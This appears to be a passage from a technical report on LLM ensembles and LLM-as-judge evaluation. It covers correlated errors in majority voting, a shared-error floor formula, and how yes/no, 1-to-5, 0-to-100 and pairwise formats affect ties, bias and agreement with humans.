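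Josef Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found a smaller benefit with six models of similar accuracy. Votes by three different models beat votes by three samples of the best model by an average of 2.7 points. On MATH-500 the gain was 2.0 points, which was not statistically significant. When Chen combined models regardless of ability, the average trio did worse than its best member, as in Kim's study.

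Liu attributes the panel's success to less correlated errors. The average correlation was 0.68 between repeated samples of one model, 0.52 between Qwen models of different sizes, and 0.47 between the four families. But Kohli's nine judges had a lower correlation, 0.39, and still had only about two effective votes. The tasks differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but low correlation alone probably doesn't explain why Liu's panel did well. The correlation measures only whether two models were both wrong, and a vote also depends on whether they gave the same wrong answer.

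### How wrong answers scatter

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Suppose two models correctly answer 204, a third overlooks a case and gets 180, and a fourth makes an arithmetic error and gets 612. The right answer wins with two votes out of four. If the models had instead been asked whether the answer is 204, the same two mistakes would probably have produced two "no" votes and a tie.

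The *shared-error floor* is the share of questions on which every member gives the same wrong answer. Nothing in the votes distinguishes these questions from ones the panel got right unanimously. Liu estimates the floor from four inputs:

- *M*, the number of models
- *a*, their average accuracy
- *ρ*, the average correlation between two models' errors
- *s*, the chance that a model that is wrong gives the one wrong answer that attracts the others.

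The formula treats each question as having its own difficulty, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1). The spread of difficulties is just wide enough to produce the correlation *ρ*, and the models err independently once the difficulty is fixed. With *k* = 1/*ρ* − 1, the floor is

*s*^*M* × the product of ((1 − *a*)*k* + *j*) / (*k* + *j*) for *j* = 0, 1, …, *M* − 1.

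The product is the chance that all the models are wrong. Its first factor is the chance that one model is wrong, and each later factor is the chance that the next model is wrong, given that all the earlier ones were. Multiplying by *s*^*M* gives the chance that they are all wrong in the same way.

### Three models that are each right 80% of the time

Suppose three models are each 80% accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Then *k* is 2.33, and the three factors are 0.20, 0.44 and 0.57. Their product is 0.050, so all three models are wrong on 5.0% of questions, compared with 0.8% if their errors were independent. Any two of them are both wrong on 8.8%. By the earlier formula for three voters, the majority is wrong on 3 × 8.8% − 2 × 5.0%, or 16.4%, of questions. It is right on 83.6%, compared with 89.6% under independence.

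On a yes/no question, all the models that are wrong give the same answer, so the floor is the full 5.0%. On an open question where 30% of errors are the same wrong answer, the floor is 0.3³ × 5.0%, or about 0.14%. The next table assumes that the other 70% of errors are all different.

| What the three votes show | Yes/no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| At least two models agree on the right answer | 83.6% | 83.6% |
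| At least two agree on a wrong answer | 16.4% | 2.1% |
| No two agree | 0% | 14.3% |

The open question turns most of the panel's wrong majorities into visible disagreements, which a designer can send to a person, but it doesn't help the panel find the right answer more often. When at least two models agree, they are right 97.5% of the time, compared with 83.6% on the yes/no question. Changing an open question into a yes/no question removes this protection, even if each model's accuracy stays the same.

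A related formula for the panel's overall accuracy is too optimistic because Liu counts ties as correct. In the example, one model is right and the other two give different wrong answers on 10.3% of questions. Counting these ties as correct gives an accuracy of 94.0%, while choosing at random among the three answers gives 87.1%. This may be one reason Liu predicted 53.1% for AIME-2025 when the panel scored 43.3%.

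### The floors that Liu measured

All four models agreed on the same wrong answer for none of the 60 AIME problems, 0.4% of MATH-500, 3.0% of GPQA and 14.3% of MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question. The rate on OlympiadBench was 4.0%, higher than on GPQA, although Liu describes such agreement as near zero in mathematics and higher in science.

Assuming a single common wrong answer was too simple for MMLU-Pro, where it predicted a floor of 41%. Liu therefore allowed for up to six common wrong answers, replacing *s*^*M* with the sum of each one's share raised to the power *M*, and the prediction fell to 15.5%. Liu estimates *s* as the share of wrong answers that match the most common wrong answer. This estimate will look high on easy questions, because when only one model is wrong, its answer is automatically the most common.

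Only six GPQA questions produced a unanimous "wrong" answer, and Liu inspected all of them. In two cases, the models were right but had written the answer in a form that the grader didn't recognise. In the other four, they shared a convention or assumption. For example, all four gave an energy per mole when the official answer was per gram.

Grading errors may have affected many more questions. The panel scored 46% on MMLU-Pro, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone scored 85% on Chen's sample of 200 questions from the same benchmark. The difference is too large for sampling to explain. If Liu's prompts or grader caused correct answers to be marked wrong, some of the 14.3% may be questions all four models answered correctly.

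The formula also relies on the assumed distribution of difficulty, because pairwise correlations alone don't determine how often a whole panel fails. Chen shows this with two sets of three models that have identical accuracies and correlations. In one set, all three models are wrong together a quarter of the time, and in the other they never are. In the 80% example above, with a correlation of 0.3, the three models could fail together on anywhere from 0% to 8.8% of questions, so the majority's accuracy could be anywhere from 73.6% to 91.2%.

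This matters more for large groups. All 67 of Chen's models failed on the same 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. With only 17 such problems, the size of the gap is uncertain. A designer needs labelled questions to estimate *a*, *ρ* and *s* anyway, so counting joint failures directly on those questions is usually the better choice.

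### Catching some shared errors on yes/no questions

Gorbett and colleagues describe a way to find some joint errors on yes/no questions without labels. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is false.

The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. After adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes, the check caught 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models accepted. It will catch fewer when models are trained to be consistent, because they seldom contradict themselves even when they are wrong.

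### 125 votes without a consistent gain

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) reached a much more negative conclusion about voting. They used five open-weight models from three families, ranging from Gemma-3-4B to Qwen3-235B. Each model answered every question 25 times, giving 125 votes per question. All the questions were yes/no or true/false. Thirty-five came from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult expert test, and there were 100 each on factual knowledge, common sense and future events.

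They tried five ways to combine the votes:

- a simple majority
- the single most confident answer
- votes weighted by the models' stated confidence
- votes weighted by how popular the models expected each answer to be
- the "surprisingly popular" answer, meaning the one that receives more votes than the models predicted.

The last rule is designed for questions where only a minority knows the right answer. Suppose 80% of people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 20% know that it is Harrisburg. The people who are wrong expect almost everyone to agree with them, while those who are right expect most others to be wrong. On average, people might predict that 92% will say Philadelphia. Since only 80% do, the rule chooses Harrisburg.

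None of the five rules consistently beat a single answer. On the Humanity's Last Exam questions, accuracy was 5.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. Choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer would have given 80% there, but on the other question sets it did no better than chance. A designer wouldn't know in advance when to reverse the rule.

Some of these tests are less informative than they seem. Humanity's Last Exam excludes questions that leading models could answer, which makes shared mistakes much more likely on the remaining questions. On the questions about future events, individual models were right only 49% to 53% of the time. When each voter is right about half the time, combining even completely independent votes adds almost nothing, so this result doesn't show that correlation was the cause.

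Other evidence does suggest that the models' forecasting errors are highly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically reported for people. As with the résumé ratings, part of this correlation comes from measuring every forecast against the same outcome.

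The common-sense results are harder to explain. GPT-OSS-20B's individual answers were right 62.5% of the time, but its majority answers were right only 38.9% of the time. For both to be true, the right answer must have received close to 40% of the votes, on average, on the questions where the majority was wrong. With votes that close, asking the questions again should often produce a different winner. Yet when Denisov-Blanch and colleagues changed how random the models' answers were, the most common answer on this question set changed in only 1.5% of cases. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from how they extracted or counted the answers.

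### Correlated choices on random strings

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether models agree even without shared knowledge. They gave the models 10,000 random 32-character strings and had them choose A, B, C or D after each one. No choice was correct, but some pairs of models still agreed more often than chance, with a Cohen's kappa as high as 0.35.

Kappa corrects for each model's overall preference for certain letters, so a shared preference for B wouldn't explain the result. The models must have responded in similar ways to particular strings. A capital C in the string, for example, might have made several of them more likely to choose C, but the experiment didn't identify the cause. The experiment shows that models can agree for reasons unrelated to knowledge, but it didn't measure how much these reasons contribute to shared errors on real questions.

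### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

Question format explains much of the difference. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues consider yes/no questions the most favourable setting for voting because the votes are easy to count. A disadvantage is that every wrong vote goes to the same answer, as the example with three models shows. Most of Liu's large gains came on mathematics problems with many possible answers.

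Wrong answers to open questions can still match, though. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also examined mathematics problems where a model's most common answer was wrong. That answer accounted for 20% to 63% of all wrong answers on AIME, depending on the model, and 65% to 87% on MATH. When several models failed on the same MATH problem, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Liu's floor for MATH-500 is low mainly because strong models get few of its problems wrong.

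Multiple-choice questions in specialist fields can be almost as bad for voting as yes/no questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but you couldn't tell which one from the votes.

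The choice of models also matters. Liu's panel had one vote from each of four large models by different developers, while the 125 votes came from only five models, each with 25 votes regardless of size. Across all the question sets, changing the randomness setting altered a model's most common answer in 2.9% of cases, so most of a model's 25 votes repeated its other votes.

Chen tested a larger group of models than Liu's panel on 79 GPQA questions, with and without the answer options. Removing the options lowered average accuracy from 66% to 51%. Without the options, all the models failed on the same 10 questions, whereas with them, each question was answered correctly by at least one model. No study has made this comparison with Liu's panel.

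Part of this difference arises because someone in a large group is likely to guess the right option. Still, it shows a drawback of open questions that the example with three models left out. Although wrong answers are less likely to match when questions are open, they are also more common. Chen's comparison records only whether each answer was right, so we can't tell how many of the ten joint failures would have looked like agreement.

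### Agreement as a sign of confidence

A designer may also use agreement to decide which answers to trust. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this with 265,000 answers that 53 people in a graduate computer science course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. The models answered each question 50 times, and Ding measured agreement as the share of those 50 answers that matched the most common one.

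Higher agreement went with better accuracy in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and question set, but the relationship was weak. The rank correlation, which is 0 for no relationship and 1 for a perfect one, ranged from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME. The full GPT-4.1 had the lowest correlation on both. In 77% of its GPQA results, at least 80% of its answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those results. GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate overall, but its answers reached that level of agreement less often, and the majority answer was wrong in 36% of the results that did.

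Some of the agreement on GPQA came from the order of the options. On 48 questions, shuffling the options lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 50% to 29%, and both models chose D less often than expected, whatever answer it contained. Panel models given the options in the same order can therefore agree partly because they share a bias toward certain positions.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, reanalysed Ding's data to find out why wrong answers agreed so strongly. They simulated independent votes, giving each question its own popular wrong answers. This reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement among wrong answers on GPQA, but only 59% to 78% on AIME. Most of the false confidence on multiple-choice questions therefore seems to come from specific wrong options that the model keeps choosing.

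Adding votes on such questions makes the majority more likely to be wrong, as with the confusing cases in the jury example. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting over 64 responses lowered small models' accuracy on most of the hard science problems tested.

Using models from different companies reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same option on 10 of 14 questions (71%), compared with 38% expected by chance. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option on 6 of 12, which wasn't clearly above chance. Some of the shared mistakes may come from errors in the official answers.

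In Liu's panel, unanimous agreement was a much better sign on mathematics than on science or general knowledge.

| Benchmark | Questions with a unanimous answer | Unanimous answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 85.0% | 99.5% |
| AIME-2024 | 33.3% | 100% |
| AIME-2025 | 20.0% | 100% |
| OlympiadBench | 53.4% | 92.5% |
| GPQA | 13.1% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 48.0% | 70.2% |

The perfect AIME scores are based on only 16 unanimous answers, so the true error rate could be as high as about 17%. The GPQA and MMLU-Pro figures may be too low because of the grading problems described above. The mixed panel was more accurate on AIME-2024, but agreement among samples of a single model was better at separating that model's right answers from its wrong ones.

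Another method takes less computation. A second model reads the first model's answer once, without solving the problem again, and the method measures how much the two models disagree. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports that this works for several pairs of models, but only if the second model is more reliable than the first. In one pairing where the second model was only one percentage point more accurate, the disagreement measure did worse than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

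Agreement can help decide whether to collect more answers, even when it is a poor guide to the truth. Ding found that stopping once a model's answers agreed would have saved 60% of the samples without changing the majority's error rate. Liu ran two models first and called on the other two only when they disagreed, which matched the full panel's accuracy with an average of 2.2 answers per problem on MATH-500 and 3.4 on GPQA, instead of four. Neither method corrects a mistake that the first answers share.

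## Five scoring formats applied to the same 15,406 answers

A checker can reply with a yes or no, a rating from 1 to 5 (often called a Likert scale), a score from 0 to 100, or a choice between two answers. Designers often pick a format for convenience, but the format affects which answers pass and how easy it is to count the checker's mistakes.

### The case for yes or no

Suppose a model has summarised a contract. A judge could rate the summary's accuracy from 1 to 10, or it could answer the question "Does the summary give the same payment deadline as the contract?" The yes/no question makes the pass condition explicit, so anyone who doubts the verdict can look up the deadline. A score of 7 has no such condition, and another judge might give the same summary a 9.

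Human raters have the same trouble. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, a review, describes studies in which raters interpreted the same criteria differently or struggled to tell neighbouring ratings apart.

For language models, the drift shows up when a designer turns a score into a pass mark. Matveyenko, Liu and colleagues had models score passages from 1 to 10 for how well they fitted a theme, then looked for the pass mark that best reproduced human researchers' decisions (*Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant*, 2025). The best match was 8 for GPT-4.1, 9 for GPT-5 and 10 for one of Nvidia's Nemotron models. A designer who switches to a newer judge and keeps the old pass mark may therefore unknowingly change how strict the check is.

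Yes/no verdicts also make it easy to count false accepts and false rejects on answers known to be right or wrong. With scores, someone has to set a pass mark first, and the error rates depend on the mark chosen.

These advantages depend on the question, because "Is this answer correct?" lets the judge decide much of what counts as a pass. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten models mark 600 answers to very hard questions as correct or incorrect, with the official answers in view. The judges averaged 96.5% accuracy but made different kinds of mistakes. False accepts made up 81% of their errors with a minimal prompt and 52% with detailed instructions and examples. On 124 items where nearly all the judges agreed, every error by Gemini 3.7 Flash was a false accept and every error by the three OpenAI models was a false reject. The correct labels on those items came from the judges' own consensus,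 so some of the "errors" may be sound minority verdicts. Even so, two equally accurate judges can differ greatly in how many wrong answers they accept and how many correct ones they reject.

### Direct tests of yes/no against ratings

In *A Scalable Framework for Evaluating Health Language Models*, Google researchers replaced rating scales for health advice with a larger number of precise yes/no questions, keeping only those relevant to each query. With these questions, both expert and non-expert human raters agreed with one another more often and took about half as long. Automated judges agreed with one another more often too. The yes/no questions were also more sensitive to small changes in an answer's quality, according to *Google launches LLM evaluation tool for health data* in Becker's Hospital Review.

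This is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reply format. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), the method also splits each broad rating into many narrow criteria. The narrower questions could explain the improvement, and rating each criterion from 1 to 5 might have worked as well. Higher agreement also doesn't show that the verdicts were right.

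Matveyenko and colleagues at the research organisation RAND asked GPT-4o whether a passage fitted a theme. They kept the question the same but took the answer either as yes or no, or as a score from 1 to 10 with a pass mark. They report results for both formats under ten matched combinations of other settings, such as the number of examples in the prompt. The 1-to-10 score agreed better with the human researchers in seven of the ten, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.512 against 0.500 for yes/no.

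That difference is tiny, and the comparison favoured the scores because the researchers chose the best pass mark for each theme using the same passages on which they then measured agreement. Yes/no replies have no pass mark to adjust. The scores' small advantage might disappear on new passages.

An adjustable pass mark can still be useful. The next table uses invented figures for one judge checking a generator that is right 80% of the time.

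| Pass mark | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 90% | 40% | 90.0% |
| 9 or more | 70% | 10% | 96.6% |

A designer who has scores can move from the first row to the second without running the judge again, but one who has yes/no replies has to rewrite the question and repeat the whole check.

In web search, the best format depended on the purpose. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (Arabzadeh and Clarke, 2025) compared several ways of having a model judge whether a document is relevant to a query. According to *TRUE* (2025), having the model choose between two documents matched human labels most closely, while yes/no replies and graded ratings better reproduced the ranking of whole search systems.

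### How many levels a scale really has

Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, isolated the reply format more thoroughly. They took 15,406 answers to 4,000 prompts, usually four answers to a prompt, from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. Three judges, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano, scored every answer in five formats:

- accept or reject
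- a rating from 1 to 5
- a score from 0 to 100
- a comparison with one fixed answer to the same prompt
- a tournament that compared every pair of answers to the prompt.

The first three formats used the same instructions except for the final line. The researchers were selecting training data, so they wanted the best answer to each prompt. When several answers tied for the top score, they picked one at random.

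The number of *effective levels* measures how finely each format separated the answers. It is one divided by the chance that two randomly chosen answers get the same score. If a judge uses four scores equally often, two answers tie 25% of the time, which gives four effective levels. If it uses one score 70% of the time and three others 10% each, two answers tie 52% of the time (0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01), which gives only 1.9.

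The table gives the range across the three judges. The last column compares each format's top choice with GPT-4's earlier scores for the same answers. A random choice would match 36% of the time.

| Format | Effective levels | Prompts with a tie for first place | Top choice matches GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% | 48–51% |
| 1 to 5 | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% | 48–58% |
| 0 to 100 | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% | 54–62% |
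| Comparison with a fixed answer | 2.7–3.9 | 23–67% | 40–53% |
| Tournament | 13.8–27.7 | 4–10% | 38–54% |

The 0-to-100 scale has 101 possible scores, but the judges used only 33 to 37 of them, mostly multiples of five. Four scores (85, 75, 65 and 45) made up 70% of those DeepSeek gave. A second measure, based on entropy, gives the scale 9 to 12 effective levels. By either measure, the scale separates answers two to three times as finely as a 1-to-5 rating, although it has about twenty times as many possible scores.

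The yes/no format left a tie for first place on more than three-quarters of the prompts, and simple arithmetic explains most of these ties. Suppose a prompt has four answers and the judge accepts each with a probability of one half, independently of the others. Exactly one answer passes in 4 of the 16 possible outcomes. Otherwise several pass or none does, so 75% of prompts end in a tie. If a stricter question led the judge to accept only a quarter of the answers, exactly one would pass 42% of the time, and ties would fall to 58%. No other pass rate gives fewer ties under these assumptions, so a yes/no question can't match the 0-to-100 scale at picking a single winner from four answers.

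### Why a tie can look like a good ranking

In an example from Gondara and colleagues, the reference ranks three answers from best to worst as *a*, *b* and *c*. A yes/no judge accepts *a* and *b* and rejects *c*. The judge has made no mistake, but someone who wants the best answer has to choose between *a* and *b* at random, and picks *a* only half the time.

Kendall's tau, a common measure of ranking quality, makes this judge look better than it is. It takes the number of pairs in the right order, subtracts the number in the wrong order, and divides the result by a number that depends on the version used. The judge puts two of the three pairs in the right order (*a* above *c*, and *b* above *c*) and ties the third. Tau-a divides by all three pairs and gives 2/3, or 0.67. Tau-b uses a smaller divisor when there are ties, here √(2 × 3), and gives 0.82.

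With real answers, this reversed the order of the formats. DeepSeek's yes/no verdicts had the highest tau-b of its five formats, at 0.548 compared with 0.515 for the 0-to-100 scale. They had the lowest tau-a, at 0.222 compared with 0.384. Tau-a is the right measure for choosing a winner because it gives no credit for a pair that the selector must settle at random.

Finer scores help only if the small differences are informative. If the judge gave *b* 85 points, *a* 80 and *c* 60, it would never choose *a*, and a tie would have been better. The last column of the table suggests that the extra levels were informative, since the 0 to 100 scale matched GPT-4's top choice more often than yes/no did for all three judges. But GPT-4 is an older model and could share errors with the judges, so this isn't evidence that the selected answers were correct.

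### Comparisons and the order of the answers

Tournaments produced the fewest ties but matched GPT-4's choices less often than 0-to-100 scores did, partly because the judges favoured answers in a certain position.

To measure position bias, the researchers had the judges compare 500 candidate answers with the fixed answer in both orders, on a scale from −2 to +2, where positive scores favour the answer shown first. Let *q* be a judge's average preference for the candidate and *b* its average preference for the first position. The average score is *q* + *b* when the candidate is shown first and −*q* + *b* when it is shown second, so the mean of the two is *b*. This gave a *b* of −0.33 for both DeepSeek and Qwen, which favoured the second position, and +0.89 for Nemotron, which strongly favoured the first. When Nemotron compared an answer with an identical copy, it declared a tie only 42% of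 the time.

The tournament showed each pair once, with the earlier-listed answer first. On prompts with four answers, Nemotron chose the first-listed answer 67.5% of the time and DeepSeek chose the last-listed one 44.6% of the time, against 25% if position had no effect. Running every comparison in both orders would cancel much of this bias, but ranking four answers would then take 12 comparisons, while scoring them separately takes four calls. The results for the two comparison formats come from an unbalanced design, and a balanced one could do better.

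### Models trained on the selected answers

Gondara and colleagues then tested whether the choice of format affected the quality of the training data. They used DeepSeek's scores to keep the best answer to each prompt, then kept the top 10%, 25% or 50% of those. They trained 66 versions of a small model, Qwen3-4B, including comparison groups trained on randomly chosen, long or unfiltered answers. On 300 new prompts, four other judges compared the trained models' replies with strong existing answers.

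When the researchers kept half of the answers, models trained on answers chosen by 1-to-5 ratings had win rates 5 to 11 percentage points higher than models trained on randomly chosen answers, depending on the evaluation judge. The gains were 4 to 9 points for 0-to-100 ratings and 3 to 9 points for yes/no questions.

The researchers could not rank the formats, since none beat another under more than one of the four evaluation judges, but this doesn't show that the formats are equally good. Yes/no did worse than the 1-to-5 rating in all 12 combinations of evaluation judge and selection rate, and worse than the 0-to-100 rating in 11. These results aren't independent, because the same trained models appear under all four judges, but they point the same way as the ties. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 3 to 5 points or more, and its confidence intervals exclude only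 differences larger than 6 to 11 points. It could therefore have missed a difference between formats about as large as the benefit of selection itself.

The formats also selected very different data. At the 10% rate, an average of only 2% of the answers chosen by either of two formats were chosen by both. These selections still produced similar models, possibly because the dataset contains many answers good enough to train on. A task with few good answers would be a harder test of the formats.

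### Agreement with people on different scales

If a designer asks for a number, the range of the scale may matter. For *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models rate the same 150 items on three scales. The items covered summaries, chatbot answers, sentence similarity, toxicity, moral choices and common misconceptions. The table shows how closely the students' average rating agreed with the models', again measured by the intraclass correlation, where 1 means identical ratings.

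| Scale | Agreement | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

The 0-to-5 scale came first overall and on four of the six kinds of item. The exceptions were sentence similarity, where 0 to 100 was best, and the chatbot answers, where 0 to 10 was best.

The students may partly explain why the 0-to-10 scale did worse. The six men agreed with one another less on that scale (0.836) than on the other two (about 0.90), while the six women agreed about equally on all three. The models' agreement with the men was 0.088 lower on the 0-to-10 scale than on the 0-to-5 scale, but their agreement with the women was only 0.026 lower. Because the groups were so small, different raters could have changed the result.

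The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of the number of levels, because raters could use fractions on every scale. Someone who can give 3.7 out of 5 can be as precise as someone who gives 74 out of 100. Li, Zhao and colleagues varied the range of the numbers and didn't test yes/no replies. Their results therefore don't conflict with the finding that a 0 to 100 scale breaks more ties than a 1 to 5 scale, which came from judges who gave whole numbers.

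How judges interpret the numbers on a scale can matter more than how many numbers it has. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that finer scales (0 to 1 with decimals, and 0 to 100) produced somewhat smaller errors than coarser ones (0.44 points compared with 0.55, after conversion to a seven-point scale). For toxicity, however, the problem came mostly from the −3 to 3 scale, on which judges rated sentences 0.31 points too toxic on average. The researchers suspect that the judges treated zero as "neutral" instead of as the midpoint between harmless and very toxic. Longer prompts that explained the scores reduced the problem.

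### Instability that a yes or no can hide

Yes/no replies look more stable than ratings, but some of that stability may come from the format itself. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges the same items with two differently worded instructions that asked for the same decision. They also repeated each instruction unchanged to see how often a judge contradicted itself. The table shows the additional drop in agreement when the wording changed.

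| Task | Possible replies | Loss of agreement from rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| The same ratings, grouped into 4–5 and 1–3 | High or low | 7.4 points |
| Decide whether a statement is true | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Choose the better of two responses | A or B | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | A or B | 3.4 points |

Grouping the five ratings into two removed about 59% of the loss on coherence. Most of the changes were a single step, such as from 3 to 4 or from 4 to 5, and fewer of these show up when the scale has fewer boundaries to cross. The researchers grouped ratings the judges had already given, so the second row doesn't show what would have happened if the judges had answered a yes/no question about coherence.

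The same arithmetic means that yes/no replies can hide a change in a judge's confidence. Suppose a judge is 95% sure that an answer is correct, but only 55% sure after a change of wording. It says yes both times and appears stable, while on a finer scale its score might have dropped from 90 to 60. Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that a small effect on yes/no questions is therefore no reason to trust yes/no judges more.

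This matters more when the verdict changes. If the answer passes either way, the user sees no difference, but the designer doesn't learn that similar answers are close to the pass/fail boundary, where a change of wording or model could reverse the verdict. A judge can also be stable without being accurate, for example if it says yes to everything.

One response is to allow a middle verdict for uncertain cases. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) let judges answer 0, 0.5 or 1 when checking how AI agents used software tools. When the researchers converted the results to two levels, the new ranking of the judges was almost unrelated to the old one (a correlation of 0.03). They conclude that the middle verdict carries useful information, but their conversion is a poor test of this because it counted every 0.5 as the correct verdict, which rewarded the judges that hedged most. A better test would have made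 the judges choose between 0 and 1.

### Recovering the degrees behind a verdict

A yes/no question can also produce a ranking if the designer records the probability the judge gave to "yes". Before a language model writes a word, it calculates a probability for each word that could come next. In the three-answer example, *a* might get 0.95, *b* 0.70 and *c* 0.20, which breaks the tie.

Matveyenko and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o. Converting the probabilities of "yes" and "no" into a score from 1 to 10 gave better agreement with human researchers than plain yes/no replies did, and agreement was higher still when they asked for a score directly. Gondara and colleagues note that their tie counts apply only when the recorded reply is the judge's most likely one.

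Probabilities can refine ratings too. Suppose a judge gives two answers 4 out of 5, but its probabilities are 60% for a 4 and 40% for a 5 on the first answer, and 60% for a 4 and 40% for a 3 on the second. The probability-weighted averages are 4.4 and 3.6. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) combined this kind of averaging with a 100-point scale and counted how often a judge's scores for two answers conflicted with its choice when it compared them directly. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, conflicts fell from 23.3% with ordinary 1-to-5 ratings to 14.9%.

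Most of that improvement was already available from G-Eval, a 2023 probability-weighting method that reduced conflicts to 15.8%. The definition of a conflict also exaggerates the benefit, because two answers with equal scores count as a conflict whenever the judge prefers one in a direct comparison. Weighted scores are rarely equal, so about half of those conflicts would disappear even if the decimals were random. New conflicts where the direct comparison was a tie would partly offset this drop.

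Wang and colleagues also trained two small models to prefer the answers that a judge had scored higher. Using weighted 100-point scores instead of plain 1-to-5 ratings raised one model's win rate against a standard opponent from 20.9% to 24.2%, and the other's from 15.1% to 18.8%. This result favours fine scores more than the training experiment by Gondara and colleagues did, but Wang and colleagues changed both the scale and the weighting, so either could explain the gain.

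Some companies don't reveal their models' probabilities. A designer can instead ask the same yes/no question ten times, with some randomness, and use the share of yes replies as the score. This works only if the replies vary. The Qwen3 judges that Yang, Hou and Yang tested almost always repeated their errors, so ten replies from such a judge would usually be all yes or all no. Both the probability and the share of yes replies measure how sure a judge is, and a judge that shares the generator's misconception may be very sure of a wrong answer.

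### Choosing a format for the job

For a pass/fail gate, a yes/no question with a written pass condition is the best starting point. In the RAND comparison, scores with a tuned pass mark were barely better, and each new judge would need its own pass mark. The designer should still measure the judge's error rates on answers with known solutions. If the relative harm of wrongly passing and wrongly failing an answer changes often, a score with an adjustable pass mark may be worth the extra work. Recording the probability of "yes" gives much of the same flexibility and shows which verdicts were close enough to send to a person.

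Plain yes/no replies are the wrong choice for a ranking because they leave too many ties. A 0-to-100 score broke the most ties of the three formats that judge each answer separately, and it needs only one call per answer. Where scores still tie, comparing the answers directly in both orders is better than picking at random. Reports of how well the ranking works should use tau-a or the share of prompts on which the top choice was right.

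Finding out what is wrong with an answer requires verdicts that identify the fault. A contract summary that scores 70 might have the wrong deadline, leave out a penalty clause or merely read badly, and the author can't tell from the score which to fix. A "no" to a question about whether the payment deadline is correct identifies the problem, but this works only for faults that someone thought to ask about.

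## Whole-answer and claim-by-claim judging of the same answers

A judge can give one verdict on a whole text, which researchers call *holistic judging*, or separate verdicts on its parts, which they call *decomposition*. Decomposition changes what the judge looks for as well as how it replies, and it can make the judge worse.

### Turning a vague criterion into five checks

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot about returning a pair of shoes. The shop accepts unworn shoes within 30 days of delivery, makes the customer pay for return postage and doesn't take back sale items. The chatbot replies that the customer can return unworn shoes within 30 days of purchase and that return postage is free.

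"Is this a good reply?" leaves the judge to decide what counts. The policy suggests five narrower questions.

| Check | Right verdict |
|---|---|
| Does the reply limit returns to unworn shoes? | Yes |
| Does the reply give a return period of 30 days? | Yes |
| Does the reply say that the period starts on delivery? | No (it says purchase) |
| Does the reply say that the customer pays for return postage? | No (it says postage is free) |
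| Does the reply say that the shop doesn't take back sale items? | No (it leaves this out) |

The reply passes two of the five checks.

Other questions about the same reply would work less well. "Is the reply accurate and complete?" combines two questions, so a judge has no right verdict for a reply that is accurate but incomplete. "Is the postage information helpful?" is vague, and the false claim could pass because free postage sounds helpful. "Does the reply mention postage?" is precise, but it only tests whether the topic appears, so the false claim would pass. "Is the return period right?" overlaps with the second and third checks, so adding it to the list would count one mistake twice.

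In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write checks under similar rules. A "yes" had to mean success, each check had to concern an essential requirement, and the wording had to be specific. The model still produced "Are the suggestions in the response actionable and clear?", which is vague and combines two questions. When the prompt told it to consider possible answers, it wrote better checks, such as whether a response had simplified a derivative to 4*x* + 5. A judge can apply that check without doing the calculus. But if the model that writes the checklist gets the derivative wrong, every judge that uses the checklist will reject the right answer.

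The five checks about the shoes would also have missed it if the chatbot had falsely added that the shop repairs shoes free for life. To catch an invented claim like this, a judge has to check whether each claim in the reply appears in the policy.

### From atomic facts to physicians' checklists

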